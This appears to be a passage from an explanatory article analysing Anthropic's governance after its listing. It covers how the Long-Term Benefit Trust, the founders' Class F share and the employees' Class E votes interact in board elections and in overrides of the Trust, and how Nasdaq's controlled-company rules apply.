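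#### The deadlock vote and vacant seats

It is also unconfirmed whether the chief executive still has the deadlock vote after the listing. International Business Times, NDTV Profit and Financial Express describe the new structure without mentioning it, but they concentrate on shareholders' votes, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

If Anthropic has removed it, the Trust's three directors can block new proposals while their fourth seat is empty. The listing has made a three–three split more likely, because the founders can now choose the other three directors.

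The accounts do not describe a new rule for filling vacancies either. If Delaware's default rule applies, all the remaining directors can now take part in filling an empty seat on the founders' side, because shareholders elect that director in a general vote.

If Razavi resigned while four Trust-appointed directors were serving, those four could choose her replacement against the Amodeis' wishes. The Trust's bloc might then win votes five to two. The founders could normally remove the new director through a general shareholder vote, so the advantage would probably not last long.

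### How founders and employees could overrule the Trust

The founders cannot overrule the Trust with the Class F share alone, but "with the employees they can overrule" it, according to thezvi's summary of the filing. The employees' votes presumably come from Class E, the only class reserved for them, which carries votes only on special matters.

Before the listing, employees had no separate role in an override. Now the founders may need their support.

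The published summaries describe Class E's votes as limited to a narrow set of matters, but do not give their weight or the majority required. It is also unclear what overruling the Trust would involve. Shareholders might replace the trustees, remove the directors the trustees had elected, or end the Trust's rights.

#### An invented example

Suppose Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes on an override, Class E has 30% and Class A has the remaining 19.9%. The table compares two possible thresholds. Anthropic may use neither, although its earlier charter set 85% for one route.

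| Supporters of the override | Votes | Enough if it needs 75%? | Enough if it needs 85%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder LLC alone | 50.1% | No | No |
| Founder LLC and all of Class A | 70% | No | No |
| Founder LLC and all of Class E | 80.1% | Yes | No |
| Founder LLC, all of Class E and a quarter of Class A | 85.1% | Yes | Yes |
| All of Class E and all of Class A | 49.9% | No | No |

With a 75% threshold, founders and employees could together override the Trust without public investors, but neither group could do it without the other.

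Whether employees could protect the Trust from an override would depend on how public investors voted. Employees with about a sixth of the Class E votes could block the override if every public investor also opposed it, but employees with more than five-sixths of those votes would have to refuse if every public investor supported it.

Anthropic might instead require the founders and Class E to approve an override separately. If each group decided by simple majority, four founders and the holders of just over half the Class E votes could approve it even if public investors objected.

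#### Whether employees would protect the Trust

Basing Class E votes on charitable pledges gives more influence to employees who have committed to giving away some of the money they could make from Anthropic. They may care more about its mission than ordinary investors do, and have less to gain personally from a higher share price.

But unlike trustees, they have a financial interest in the company. They depend on it for their salaries and may keep a lot of stock after making a pledge. A higher share price also gives the charities they support more money. An employee who wants to fund malaria treatment, for example, could have a sincere reason to oppose a long delay in releasing a profitable model.

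Employees also work for the Amodeis, two of the founders, and executives can influence who gets hired, promoted and paid in stock. An employee might hesitate to vote against the chief executive, particularly if the vote were not secret.

If the Trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute, he and his sister would need two other founders to direct the Class F share, and then enough employees to complete the override. OpenAI's directors reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 only after employees threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees might be able to get the same result by voting, without risking their jobs.

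### What happens when the founders or the Trust lose their special shares

The founders' control has no fixed end date. International Business Times reports that a 450-day transition out of it begins once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. At the end of the transition, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them.

Five of the seven founders therefore have to leave before the process can start, and it takes 540 days from the fifth departure. If the fifth founder left on 1 January 2031, the two special classes would last until late June 2032. The Class F share might keep its full voting power during that time, which would let the last two founders, or even a single remaining one, direct 50.1% of the general vote for almost 18 months.

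Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors outside the Trust's control. If an override needs votes from Class F and Class E, the founders and employees would also lose their power to overrule the Trust.

#### Three-year terms

Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms, according to the Reuters report that KSL published. Shareholders will elect one group each year. With seven directors, two groups will have two members and one will have three.

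Companies once commonly used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers. Because of them, someone who bought most of Anthropic's voting stock could not replace the whole board at the next annual meeting. If the buyer could vote on all seven seats, winning a majority would take at least two annual elections. This century, large American companies have mostly moved to electing every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders.

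As long as the Trust keeps its Class T stock, such a buyer could elect at most three directors, which is less than a majority, and staggered terms would slow even that. Staggered terms would provide much more protection if the Trust had also lost its right to elect directors.

#### If the Trust's stock ended first

Anthropic has also planned for the possible end of Class T stock. Its stated aim, quoted by KSL, is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Which of the two special shares ended first would matter a great deal. The last two rows of this table are inferences that assume the Trust's seats would pass to a general vote.

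| Special shares still in existence | Who could choose the Trust's four directors | Who could choose the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class T and Class F | The Trust | Founder LLC |
| Class T only | The Trust | Class A shareholders |
| Class F only | Founder LLC | Founder LLC |
| Neither | Class A shareholders | Class A shareholders |

If Class T ended first, four founders could choose the entire board. Directors would still have a PBC's duty to balance three interests, but no separate body could dismiss them for doing it badly.

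### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq treats a company as controlled if one person, group or organisation holds more than half the voting power for electing directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of its board.

Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, which broadly means that they are not executives and have no relationship with the company likely to affect their judgement. It also has independence rules for the committees that set executives' pay and nominate directors. A controlled company is exempt from these requirements, but it must still have an independent audit committee.

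Anthropic plans to use the exemption for only one committee. According to Financial Express, its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, and a majority of its board is independent. Two of the six directors serving at the time were the Amodeis, so the other four, including Razavi, must all have counted as independent.

#### The nominating committee

Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Such committees usually recommend board candidates and may also advise on who should sit on the board's other committees.

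The trustees can choose the Trust's directors without this committee. Its recommendations should matter most for the three other seats, where Founder LLC has the final vote. Daniela Amodei, who sits on the committee, can therefore help recommend a candidate for one of those seats and then, as a founder, help elect that person. She would have more influence over the Trust if the committee also vetted the trustees' candidates or decided which directors oversaw safety.

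Oddly, the exemption lets Anthropic put a founder on this committee only because disinterested trustees control most of the board's seats. Nasdaq's rule applies regardless of why the controlling shareholder has its votes.

#### The safety and risk committee

When Anthropic filed in October, its safety and risk committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Neither is an Anthropic executive. The Trust appointed Narasimhan and probably Liddell.

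Under Delaware's default rules, a two-member committee can act only if both members attend and agree, so either can block a recommendation. If one left, the other could act alone. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the committee can stop a model's release or only advise the board. If it can stop a release, these two directors could matter more to safety than the full board, where the Trust's appointees might lack a majority.

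The Trust cannot appoint committee members directly, because the board normally does that. A board majority could add or replace members. With one Trust seat empty, the directors outside the Trust's bloc could do this alone if the chief executive still had the deadlock vote.

### Whether public investors have too little say

According to Protos, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they could not change the result of a general vote "regardless of how they vote". Anthropic also said that the structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors, and that the founders' and the Trust's interests might differ from other shareholders'. Public investors bear losses but cannot dismiss directors they think are running the company badly.

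Control by insiders can also harm people outside the company. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which spent years resisting shareholder activists who wanted to raise concerns about children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle child-safety claims. Anthropic's investors might one day press for more caution too, and its founders could outvote them.

Investors knew the terms before they bought. Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and priced it above the initial range of $70 to $78. This is evidence that buyers would accept weak votes at that price, but not that they thought the arrangement was good. Lukas Muehlbauer, an associate at the research firm IPOX, told The Korea Times that some buyers may simply have been afraid of missing out.

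Investors also keep some influence without a decisive vote, because Anthropic will probably need more money from them or from lenders later. The company has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal, though only $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in November, so it can pay next year's bills without pleasing investors.

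### Whether the founders should be able to prevail over the Trust

Anthropic's main reason for giving its founders control is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020, and none has left Anthropic since. They understand AI far better than most shareholders and probably better than most of the trustees. Spreading control among seven people also makes the company less dependent on one person than SpaceX is on Elon Musk.

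The Class F share may also protect the Trust. If public investors controlled the general vote, a hedge fund that wanted faster releases could try to elect three sympathetic directors, then look for one more vote on the board. Founder LLC can prevent this. If an override now requires the founders' consent, investors also cannot overrule the Trust on their own.

The objection is that the Trust was supposed to check the company's leaders, who are the founders. They have a lot of money at stake. At the offer price, Dario Amodei would keep shares worth about $4 billion even after giving away 80%. He and his colleagues may also be too confident that Anthropic needs to stay ahead of less careful competitors. Trustees with no stake in the company are most useful when they disagree with the founders, which is also when the founders would have a reason to overrule them.

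The founders' need for employee support makes an override harder, especially if many employees would refuse to help weaken the Trust. How much harder depends on the threshold and on how Anthropic distributes Class E votes. A founder who sided with the trustees could also matter, since an override would fail if four of the seven founders opposed it.

The Trust may also gain control too late. thezvi expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks this will happen well after the company expects AI progress to become explosive. He also describes Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. If he is right, Anthropic will make its most dangerous decisions while founders and employees can still overrule the Trust together.
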